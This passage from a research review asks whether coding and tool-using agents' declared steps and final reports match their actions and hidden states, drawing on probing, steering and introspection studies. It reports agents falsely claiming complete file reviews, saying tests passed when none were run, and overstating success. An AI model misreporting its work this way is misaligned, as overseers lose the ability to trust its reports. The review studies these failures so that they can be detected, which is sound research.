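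Wu and colleagues also separated the model's choice from the meaning of the request by changing the order of the tool list, which sometimes changed which tool the model chose. A predictor that ignores the order makes the same prediction for both orders, so it can't distinguish the two choices. The final-layer hidden states of Gemma 3 4B matched the choice the model made with the same tool order 172 times and the choice it made with the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Only Gemma's final-layer states clearly contained information about the coming choice beyond the meaning of the request, and no model passed the same test at the middle layers the researchers examined.

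But a signal that reflects the prompt can still cause the call. When Wu and colleagues added the difference between two tools' averages to the hidden state, eight models switched to the target tool in 56–78% of pairs. Adding random vectors of the same length caused a switch in at most 3 of 210 pairs.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) show how a prompt can create such a signal. They gave Qwen3-8B pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the model called a tool for one and answered in text for the other. With its reasoning mode off, the model had to choose immediately. When they copied just the layer 24 hidden state at the end of the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt, the model called a tool every time.

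The average difference between the two versions also changed whether the model called a tool in long telecom-support conversations with many tools. Adding it caused a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it removed 36.7% of calls. A random vector changed the decision at most 1.5% of the time.

But much of the tendency to call a tool came from the standing instructions, mainly from the template that shows the model how to format a call. With a neutral request, the average probability of a call was 0.85, and verbs such as "discuss" lowered it to 0.004. On its own, the template brought the probability close to 1 for both kinds of request, and without it the model almost never called a tool.

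An agent's prompt contains a template like this in every turn. A probe that predicts a call at the start of turn 9 may therefore be detecting a default that has been in place since turn 1. To find a new decision, researchers would have to look for a change from the previous turn, such as in which tool the model is most likely to call or what information the call would retrieve.

### Needing a tool and calling one

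A model's hidden states can also contain information that its tool calls don't reflect. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model needs a tool for a given task. The tasks ranged from ordinary multiplication to arithmetic with trillions, and from the capital of France to facts about invented places. A task counted as needing a tool if the model got it wrong without one. Probes using the hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted this need with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

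The models still called tools far too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Instructing models to reason first about whether they needed a tool prevented some unnecessary calls but also discouraged necessary ones. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't produce a valid call. A supervisor who relied on its text would have recorded a step that never took place.

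*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan et al., 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model needs a tool unless it answers correctly in all ten attempts without one. Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, tool use didn't match need in 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B mostly used the calculator when it didn't need it. Llama 3.2 3B often didn't use it when it needed to, and its calls barely tracked need. It used the calculator for about 25% of the problems where it needed help and 31% of those where it didn't.

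Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. When the model's action didn't match the need, the first probe was usually still right about the need. They conclude that most of the mismatch arises between recognising the need and acting on it, and call this a knowing-doing gap.

This conclusion treats the probe's output as the model's own assessment. But the researchers trained the probe to predict correctly whether a tool was needed, and nobody trained the model to act on what the probe detects. Most errors could therefore appear to come from the second stage even if the model never assessed whether it needed a tool. The researchers also found that the directions for need and for calling were almost perpendicular just before the output. That is weak evidence of a specific failure, because two random directions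 in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016.

The information is still useful. When Cheng and colleagues used the probe to control whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator, mismatches on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Sun and colleagues used their probe to choose the opening sentence of each reply, which reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

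Together, the two studies suggest that an internal signal that the model needs outside help may not lead to a call, and that a call may occur without that signal. A log that marks a new step at each call would miss the first case and add a false boundary in the second.

### What reasoning changes before a call

gpt-oss-20b's next move was easier to predict from its hidden states after it reasoned than before, which suggests that the model had not settled everything at the start of the turn. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model move through grids towards a goal. They trained a small network to predict its next ten moves, all at once, from hidden states recorded either just before or just after its reasoning. The network predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from the later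 states and 41.5% from the earlier ones, compared with 25% for guessing.

A predicted sequence counted as correct only if every move was right. The later states gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, but the earlier states did better for sequences of five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the wider route to the next move.

The evidence for the longer plan is thin. The earlier states gave the right five moves in only about 22 of the 300 test runs (7.3%). Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak comparison because an agent in a corridor often repeats the same move. The earlier states also contained a better map of the grid, with about 75% of cells correct compared with 60% after reasoning, and the network might have worked out a likely route from that map. Larger networks didn't consistently do better,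 which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The improvement for the next move is more convincing, and it fits the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, who used the same model. When they forced the agent to choose during the first tenth of its reasoning, the move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35. By the final quarter, this had risen to 0.92. So although probes can often tell early on whether a model will call a tool, the model may not yet have settled on a particular action. The agent in the grid had to move every turn. Coding agents also call a tool in almost every turn, so a new step would show in what they look for or change, not in whether they call a tool.

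*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) shows that reasoning can determine which action an agent takes. The agents in its experiment had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. A background program occasionally switched a file's lock and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The agent had to work that out from the history, which stayed in its prompt. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, about 2% did.

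A string of dots the same length as the reasoning didn't produce this benefit, and neither did an accurate table of the locks. The researchers also gave the model reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The model acted on that reasoning even where its own history contradicted it, so its choice of command can't have been fixed before the reasoning began.

The experiment also shows that a tool result doesn't necessarily change what an agent does as soon as it arrives. In one test, an announcement made one of the agent's earlier notes wrong. Mouseli and Moayedi measured how far the next command followed the new information, from 0 (no overall response) to 1 (a full response). Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 when it acted at once and 0.33 when it reasoned first. The announcement was in the prompt both times, so much of the response depended on what the model wrote afterwards.

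### Calls that belong together

Since one step can include several calls, the internal unit might be a group of calls. Sun and Kazakov showed that a probe can tell whether one call supplied information for another. Their probe also detected indirect links, in which the result of one call feeds a second call, whose result feeds a third. It detected links between the first and last calls in such chains with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.823 for a baseline that used only the order of the calls. A probe on Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.967.

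The probe seemed to follow the pattern of links more than the specific values in the results. Replacing a customer or order number in a result with another valid one barely changed the links it found, but replacing a whole result with an empty one changed them substantially. The probe no longer did better than call order on a benchmark where the model writes all its calls at once, since the order there already reveals the links.

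Hidden states therefore carry information about how calls connect across a run. But connected calls don't always belong to the same step. In the invented repair, the agent finds the mistaken day count in turn 8 and uses it to search for related code in turn 9, yet it reports a new step between the two turns. In turns 1 and 2, it reads two files as part of one step, though the second read may not depend on the first. Researchers could test whether calls within a reported step are connected more often than calls in different steps, comparing only pairs of calls that are equally far apart.

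Mehta and Datta looked instead for a change that builds up over several calls. They ran a question-answering agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the runs' hidden states at the same point. When the states were more alike at the fourth call, the runs also varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). This pattern did not appear at the first two calls, so the agent might have been settling on an approach over the first few searches. However, similarity in the text the runs had retrieved predicted their consistency better (−0.63), and accounting for that text removed the link with hidden states. The hidden states may have been alike only because the runs had retrieved similar text.

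### How far a call can lag

A tool call can come after the first readable sign of it by the full length of the model's reasoning. That length averaged between about 160 and 1,060 tokens in the groups of unsteered responses that Esakkiraja and colleagues compared. If the early sign is only a default set by the prompt, the real decision comes later and the lag is shorter. In the grid experiment, the lag was typically about half the length of the reasoning.

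Both lags fit within one turn, so the tool call could reasonably approximate when the change happened if the analysis is of whole turns, but not if it is of individual sentences.

A longer lag would require the model to choose a tool call before making one or more other calls. The five-move predictions in the grid are weak evidence of this, but they were usually wrong, and an agent can change its plan after each new result. No study has measured a lag of several turns in an agent doing ordinary work.

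Tool calls may still reveal a change sooner than the agent's announcements do. In the invented repair, a supervisor who read the search terms in turn 3 would have noticed the change a turn earlier than one who waited for the announcement. The tool's name alone would not have revealed the change, because a search can also continue an old step.

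## Do the steps agents report match what they did?

The steps agents declare match their actions better than chance, but only loosely. Their closing reports leave out most individual actions and often overstate what the work achieved. The studies below compare agents' reports with their tool calls and the results. None recorded hidden states, so they can show whether reports match an agent's behaviour but not whether they match its internal processing.

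### Matching actions to hypotheses

Wei's coding agents had to state each new hypothesis about the cause of a fault. An agent could comply by inserting these statements at arbitrary points, so Wei tested whether the actions after each statement fitted its hypothesis.

Wei deleted the declarations, removed every repetition of the hypotheses from the remaining text, and split each run into blocks at the points where the declarations had been. Wei then gave a language model one block at a time, with all the hypotheses from that run, and asked it to choose the one the agent had been following. The wrong options therefore concerned the same task and used similar words. The deletions mattered because the model could match the text when the declarations stayed in, and it scored 57.6% in that condition.

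| Blocks | Method | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared, 49 runs | Language model | 48.4% | 22.2% |
| Declared, same 49 runs | Word matching | 35.3% | 22.2% |
| Declared, 374 runs | Language model | 49.5% | 20.8% |
| Equal length, same 374 runs | Language model | 43.1% | 20.8% |

The word-matching control uses no language model. It compares the words in a block with those in each hypothesis and gives more weight to words that are rare in that run. Its advantage over guessing was half the language model's, so shared vocabulary accounts for much of the match.

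In a second control, Wei shuffled which hypothesis counted as correct for each block. This control used a different sample of 51 runs with more hypotheses per run, which lowered chance accuracy to 10.2%. Shuffling reduced the model's accuracy from 21.9% to 10.8%, so its original score depended on the real pairing of blocks and hypotheses.

The comparison with equal-length blocks is the best evidence about the boundaries themselves. If an equal-length block covered work on two hypotheses, the hypothesis that took up more of it counted as correct. The model did better with the declared blocks in 162 runs and with the equal-length blocks in 100, and the two tied in 112 (p = 0.0002). The declarations therefore seem to mark better places to cut than a fixed interval. But the model kept more than three-quarters of its advantage over guessing with equal-length blocks. An agent's work on one hypothesis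 is mostly continuous, so many blocks remain recognisable even when the cuts are badly placed.

Part of the remaining difference may exist because Wei skipped blocks with fewer than 200 characters. This removed more declared blocks than equal-length blocks. Short blocks are the hardest to match, so skipping them favored the declared blocks in the comparison.

Word matching scored about the same on both kinds of block in the 374 runs (31.6% and 30.5%). Wei concludes that the declared boundaries group actions by purpose, not vocabulary. That is plausible, but a language model can also detect that two passages are about the same subject even when they share few words, so the result doesn't fully separate purpose from subject.

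### Where the declarations fall

Wei also moved every cut earlier or later by the same number of messages and repeated the matching test on the 51 runs:

| Shift in messages | 8 earlier | 4 earlier | 2 earlier | None | 2 later | 4 later | 8 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.5% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% | 12.5% |

Accuracy was highest when the cuts came two messages before the declarations, though that advantage might be noise. Even cuts four messages early did as well as the declared ones, while accuracy fell steadily as the cuts moved later. Wei suggests that agents recognise a new direction before they write it down.

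The peak could also come from the evidence that prompted each declaration. Two messages are usually about one turn, so moving the cut back by two puts the last tool result before the declaration into the new block. In the invented repair, that would move turn 8, where the agent finds the mistaken day count, into the block for the hypothesis about the day count. The model could match turn 8 to that hypothesis because the hypothesis describes what the agent had just read, even if the agent hadn't changed direction before reading it. Repeating the test with the agent's commands but not their results would help separate these explanations.

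Wei then tested whether a reader could find the boundaries without knowing how many there were. Wei read 13 runs, seeing only the commands, their outputs and machine-written descriptions of each command, and marked 62 possible boundaries. Of the 40 declared boundaries, 24 had a mark within one step, compared with 11.5 expected from 62 random marks. The other 38 marks matched no declared boundary.

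Wei, the reader, had an interest in the result and knew what kind of boundary to look for. Wei also chose the number of matches as the main measure only after calculating the standard scores, which made the marks look barely better than random. But Wei did not know the software projects well, and an expert might have found more boundaries. The test is reasonable evidence that an agent's visible behaviour contains clues to its declared steps, but a poor guide to how many of those steps an outsider could find.

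A simple rule based on test runs did no better than chance at finding the boundaries. A strict version, which marked only commands that ran a test suite, matched 4 of the 40 boundaries, against 5.6 expected by chance. A broad version, which marked anything resembling a check, matched 29, but it placed 273 marks, and that many random marks would have matched 29.4. Splitting a log after every test is therefore a poor substitute for using the agent's declarations.

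One reason may be that agents often change hypotheses without a clear failure. A language model reviewed 50 of the steps and judged that 20 ended because the agent switched to another hypothesis and only 9 because evidence had refuted the current one. Most of the others ended when the run did. These labels come from a single model, but they suggest that a search for failed predictions would miss many declared boundaries.

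Some boundaries also had an outside cause. After an agent failed twice, a reviewer model that could see the correct repair rejected the agent's current approach and suggested a direction to investigate. An agent that then declared a new hypothesis was responding to a visible instruction, so its declaration is weak evidence that it could detect a change of direction by itself.

### Does asking for steps change the work?

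Telling an agent to declare every hypothesis may make it work through hypotheses one at a time instead of mixing several. Wei did not collect matching runs without the instruction, so the size of this effect is unknown. The declarations made up nearly a tenth of what the agents wrote.

Other experiments show that asking an agent for explicit steps can change its work considerably. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched planning on and off while keeping the rest of the harness the same. With planning on, the agent had to write a plan before acting and could update it with a special tool. The harness showed the agent the current plan before every later turn. The table gives results on 500 real software faults for three of the four models.

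| Model | Median turns, no plan | Median turns, plan | Solved, no plan | Solved, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 5 | 40 | 13.6% | 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 108 | 74 | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68 | 53 | 69.0% | 68.6% |

The smallest model ended 68.6% of its runs before editing any file when it had no plan, and 27.8% when it had one. The two larger models finished sooner with a plan, mainly because they spent fewer turns checking their repairs. Planning made little difference to the length of runs for the fourth model, Nemotron-3 120B.

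With the planning instruction, one model thus added whole stages of work, and others shortened a stage. If researchers recorded hidden states only in runs with such an instruction, they might find clear shifts between steps, but the same agent might not produce those shifts without it. Fan and colleagues changed several things at once, including showing the plan repeatedly, so their results don't isolate the effect of declaring a step. An instruction like Wei's, which only asks for short statements, might disturb the work less.

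Asking for a report at the end seems safer. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of an agent's instructions in 21,120 runs with four older models. The standard instructions were to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, fix it and check the fix. Adding a summary of changes as a last step barely altered the order of work or the success rate for three of the models. The fourth, DeepSeek-R1, began producing faulty tool calls, as it did after several other changes to the instructions.

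The agents also had habits that didn't depend on the instructions. Without a plan, Devstral-small still mostly went through the four standard phases in order, and GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproducing the fault. When the plan put repairing the fault before reproducing it, Devstral-small still reproduced it first. Some of the structure in agents' work therefore comes from training, not from being asked to describe it. The same training could let an agent list believable steps by naming the usual phases, whatever it had actually done.

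### One claim, many actions

To compare retrospective reports with behaviour, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched the claims in each report to logged actions in 5,115 of their 5,851 coding sessions. They used fixed rules where a claim named a file or command, and a language model for most of the rest. Their first measure is the share of logged actions that the report leaves out:

omission = 1 − (actions that some claim refers to / all logged actions)

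The average omission was 0.906, which gives the figure of about one action in eleven. But the method links each claim to at most one action, so for a typical report with four claims and a log with 59 actions, omission can't be lower than 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. If an agent edited 12 files and reported "I updated all 12 files", the measure would count 11 of the edits as missing.

Counting omitted actions is a poor test of reported steps because each step is a group of actions. A report that divides 59 actions into four sensible steps would be a good summary, yet it would score as badly as one that mentions four actions and ignores the rest. To test the steps, researchers would have to assign every action to a step and check whether the groups make sense.

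The measure also compares an agent's final message with the log of the whole session. If the developer made several requests, the agent's earlier messages may have already covered much of the work that counts as omitted.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model reconstruct the types of action from the report alone. Its average score was 0.202, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction. Length limits this score too, because a list of four correct actions for a log of 59 would score about 0.13.

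### When a report follows the plan

The same study compared what agents had planned, done and reported. The researchers sorted every planned step, logged action and claim into six types, such as reading, writing and executing, which gave them three sequences per session. They compared sequences using LCS, the length of the longest series of types that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed:

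divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / planned steps

repair = LCS(report, plan) / claims − LCS(report, log) / claims

Divergence is 0 if the whole plan appears in the log in order, and 1 if none of it does. Repair is positive if the report fits the plan better than it fits the log, as if the agent had repaired its account of its work. The term does not refer to repairing code.

Suppose an agent plans to read some code, edit it, run the tests and update the documentation. It reads two files, edits the code, reads another file and updates the documentation, but never runs the tests. It then reports that it edited the code, ran the tests and updated the documentation.

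| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute, write |
| Log | read, read, write, read, write |
| Report | write, execute, write |

The plan and the log share the sequence read, write, write, so divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. All three claims fit the plan, but only two fit the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33. The claims refer to two of the five logged actions, so omission is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

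Average divergence between the plan and the log was 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with both. The report resembled the plan more than the work (positive repair) in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions with all three records, and median repair was exactly zero. But repair tended to rise with divergence (a correlation of 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports move back towards the plan when agents abandon it.

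Part of that rise is built into the formulas. A report can fit the plan better than the log only by including planned steps that are missing from the log, and divergence measures how many of those there are. It follows that

repair ≤ divergence × (planned steps / claims)

If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan, so anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and repair can't be positive. With the typical six planned steps and four claims, a divergence of one third limits repair to 0.5. In the example above, repair is at its limit of 0.25 × 4/3 = 0.33.

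The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, which hardly changed the result but doesn't remove this limit. A better control would replace each report with one of the same length from another session and recalculate repair. The result would be evidence that agents' accounts drift towards their plans only if repair rose more steeply with the real reports than with the replacements. Until someone makes that comparison, the drift is plausible but its size is unknown.

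Six types of action are also too few to catch many false claims. If the agent in the example had edited the code twice and never changed the documentation, its sequence of action types would be the same, and so would its score.

The researchers checked the language models' output by hand. Plan extraction passed, although about a fifth of the extracted steps were not in the agent's text. Judgments of whether the log supported a claim failed. Of 99 claims that the rules couldn't classify, the model labeled 66 as supported, while the human coder labeled 36. In one report, the agent said that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files. Agreement between the model and the coder was so low (0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) that the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported.

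The researchers pooled steps from task lists and prose plans, even though the two sets agreed poorly. An agent can report coarse steps in its task list and fine ones in its prose during the same session. A shift in hidden states might match the start of a task-list item, a step in a prose plan, both or neither, so researchers should test the two sets separately.

### Steps that agents call finished

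A report can also mark a step as complete when it isn't. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied sessions from the same public collection as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. They began with cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of 339 such claims, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. Only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent took, when it took them or what they changed.

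In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The merge and the test results were real, but the step wasn't finished because the agent had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository.

Users probably notice broken software more easily than a false account of what the agent did, so 3.8% may be too low. Yang and colleagues avoided relying on complaints by checking 435 randomly sampled reports against the records that preceded them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports.

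In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured overclaiming under controlled conditions. They gave 12 models five tasks, each of which involved reviewing at least 100 files and writing a one-page brief. The tasks included a security audit, a decision on whether to release some software and a check of mathematical proofs. Each model did every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The commercial models' context windows were large enough for them to read every file in a task.

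The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached the model. A language model then compared the list of unread files with the agent's account of its review.

| Outcome | All runs | Incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read something from every file | 32.1% | – |
| Agent missed files and said so | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Agent missed files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 27.5% |
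| Agent missed files and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Every model gave a misleading account in more than half of its incomplete runs, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning that the review was incomplete. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The type of misleading account also varied by model. Grok 4.6 rarely claimed a full review but usually did not mention that its review was incomplete.

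These rates don't describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues built large, complicated collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. But the false claims contradicted records the agents could see, and the prompts didn't pressure the agents to hide anything.

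The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more (76.8%), but the admission did warn the user that defects might remain.

A false claim of completion can still mark a real boundary. Suppose an agent reads 60 of 100 files, starts writing its brief and reports that it has finished the review. It did switch from reading to writing at that point, and its hidden states may have shifted there too. A true claim can also come late, as when an agent announces a change of approach several turns after making it. Researchers therefore need to check separately whether a reported boundary is in the right place and whether what the agent says about the step is true.

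In a second experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are separate agents that carry out part of the work. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 runs when subagents were prohibited to 195 of 600 when they were required. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading account rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but misleading accounts still fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%.

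When a subagent does the reading, the main agent may report a step that it didn't carry out. Any internal shifts during that step would occur in the subagent, and the main agent's hidden states would reflect only the request it sent and the answer it received. A comparison of reported steps with internal shifts would have to exclude these steps or include recordings from both agents.

### Asking the agent directly

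Agents can often describe much more of their work than their reports contain. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stopped coding agents at four points in each of 37 tasks, copied the run and questioned the copy. The 4,799 questions were about facts of the run, such as which test scripts the agent had created and what each one did. They also gave the questions to an observer model, varying how much of the record it saw.

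| Who answered, and from what | Correct |
|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | 93.6% |
| Observer with the complete record | 92.7% |
| Observer with everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| Observer with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |

The missing information was therefore still available to the agent when it wrote its reports. Two people examined a sample of the facts the reports failed to convey and found that more than half of the shortfall came from things the reports mentioned in too little detail. Adding just a mention of an event did not help the observer answer questions about it, but adding specific evidence from the run did.

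A supervisor might therefore learn more about where an agent's steps began by questioning a copy of the agent than by reading the agent's summary.

However, the agent did barely better than an observer with the complete record. The study could hardly have found a large advantage from having done the work, because Xu and colleagues took the questions from the record and kept only those that could be at least partly answered from it. They tested knowledge of behaviour, which an agent can get from its transcript, so the high score doesn't show that the agent's answers depend on its internal state.

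## Can a model detect a shift in its own internal state?

Some language models can report that researchers have altered their hidden states, and some can identify which sentence the change affected, even though the text stays the same. Nobody has shown that a model can detect the shifts that occur naturally as it works. If an agent can't detect its own internal shifts, its reported steps can match them only through the visible text or because something else causes both.

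### Four conditions for an introspective report

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's description of its internal state as introspective: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. These conditions are hard to meet when the model is describing a step boundary.

Accuracy means that the description is correct. In the invented repair, the agent correctly says that the program saves the wrong day. But the boundary it reports at gap 8 is accurate about its own processing only if that processing shifted there. The hidden states changed at gap 7, so the report is accurate only if an error of one gap is allowed.

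A description is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes. If researchers moved the shift from gap 7 to gap 5, the reported boundary should move too. An agent that listed the usual phases of a repair might be accurate without being grounded. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training.

Internality means that the state influences the description inside the model, without passing through text the model has already written. This is the hardest condition for an agent to meet. Suppose the shift at gap 2 caused the agent to search for time-zone code in turn 3. The search terms stay in the transcript. If the agent reads them and concludes that it has started a new step, the shift did cause the report, but any reader of the transcript could have reached the same conclusion. To test for internality, researchers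 therefore have to move the shift and check that the report moves with it, while keeping the agent from writing or doing anything revealing in between.

Metacognitive representation means that the model registers a fact about its own state before describing it, instead of only putting the state into words. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model's neurons so that it says "love". If asked what it is thinking about, the model might answer "love" without having recognised anything about itself. Similarly, an agent with a new plan will write about it whether or not it has registered that the plan changed. Asking the agent which turn its approach changed in is a better test, because it can't answer just by stating the plan. Lindsey provides only indirect evidence that any model has metacognitive representations.

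### Concept injection

Lindsey tested Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its hidden state just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average hidden state for many other words. The remaining vector represents "dust".
3. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
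4. Add a multiple of the vector to the hidden states at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

To succeed, the model had to give a coherent answer, say that it detected an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. The required order enforces internality, meaning that the model must detect the injection from its internal state rather than by reading its own output. In one failure, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer, so it could have learned about the injection from the word it had written.

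Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The same vectors didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement.

The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two open models, which detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms without an explanation. An agent normally gets no such explanation while working, so announcing a step is probably more like the harder version of the test.

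Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a retrospective report. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude models usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the hidden states of the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often claimed the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the reply didn't have a similar effect. The visible text was the same each time, so the answer depended on hidden states from before the reply.

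A retrospective report could draw on earlier hidden states in the same way, unless the harness had replaced the early turns with a summary. The replaced-word effect was also strongest at a different layer from the detection of injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms, so a model that succeeds at one introspective task may fail at another.

### Which sentence did the researchers disturb?

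For step boundaries, locating a change is more relevant than naming a concept. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, gave Llama 3.1 8B ten short sentences, added a vector to its hidden states at one of them, and asked which sentence contained the injected thought. They used each of the ten positions equally often, so a preference for one position could not raise the score. At the best layer and injection strength, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

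In a yes-or-no version of the test, the injection made the same model more likely to answer "yes" even to unrelated questions, so its apparent success did not reflect detection. With a strong injection at layer 0, the log-odds of answering "yes" rose by 3.19 when the question was whether the model had detected an injected thought, and by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

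The model could locate injected vectors only when they were added in early layers, and its accuracy was at or below chance from layer 11 of 32 onward. A vector added at a late layer can influence the answer only through the few layers that remain. If the shift between an agent's steps appears mainly in late layers, the agent might be unable to report it even though a probe could find it.

Hahami and colleagues also made the task easier by starting the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model only had to supply a sentence number. An agent reporting step boundaries also has to decide whether there is a boundary at all. The test in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* changes the hidden state of one of ten words or of none, so it measures both whether a model can detect a change and whether it can locate it. The table averages the results over six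 ways of labelling the words.

| Model | Changed word identified | "None" when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

All three models located changes far more accurately than chance (10%), but Llama reported a change in over a third of the trials that had none. The test used only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy for ordinary concepts would be lower.

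The meaning of an injected concept might also draw the model to a sentence. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using meaningless disturbances, either setting random entries of the model's internal vectors to zero or adding random noise. Eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters then chose which of two sentences had been disturbed. All reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%, compared with 50% by chance.

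Most of these models also passed a yes-or-no test. When there was no disturbance, none reported one in more than 12.6% of trials. At the highest noise level, most reported one in at least 95.9% of trials. The noise did not cause a similar rise in "yes" answers to questions whose correct answer was "no", so the explanation Hahami and colleagues found for Llama doesn't account for this result.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

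A model can contain clear information about a disturbance and still fail to report it. The table compares OLMo 3 32B, an open model, with a probe on the nine-sentence test from *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, where chance is 11.1%.

| Version of the model | Layer disturbed | Probe | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
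| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the probe almost always found the disturbed sentence, while the model was only guessing. The probe scored 37.2% even when the model's weights were still random. A strong disturbance therefore leaves a trace that a simple classifier can find in an untrained network. A trained model may succeed by detecting this trace, which wouldn't show that it can inspect the rest of its processing.

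The disturbances in the table were also very large, with each added vector four times as long as a typical hidden state. If the vector were at right angles to the hidden state, their sum would point about 76 degrees away from the original state.

Ferrara asked eight open models whether their computation had been altered, and none did better than chance. In all 94 usable trials with an alteration and all 96 without one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered that nothing had changed, so its answers had an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. But its stated confidence in those answers averaged 0.62 with an alteration and 0.86 without, and using confidence to distinguish the two kinds of trial gives an AUROC of 0.647.

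A probe on the same model detected alterations with 95.8% accuracy, so the hidden states contained much of the information. A little of it affected the model's stated confidence, and none of it affected the yes-or-no answer. Training can correct this failure, since a version of the model fine-tuned to report such alterations was right in all 200 test trials.

The confidence result might only mean that the alteration made the model less confident about everything. Asking for its confidence in unrelated answers would test this. The result also comes from the model with the largest effect of the eight. Still, it is a good reason to ask an agent how likely it is that a new step has begun, since a yes or no answer could hide a weak signal.

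Ferrara also asked three of the models to give the number of the layer where the alteration was. They declined to name one in 967 of 1,184 trials. This doesn't contradict the results with sentences, because sentence numbers appear in the prompt, whereas there is little reason to expect that a model can identify its own layers by number.

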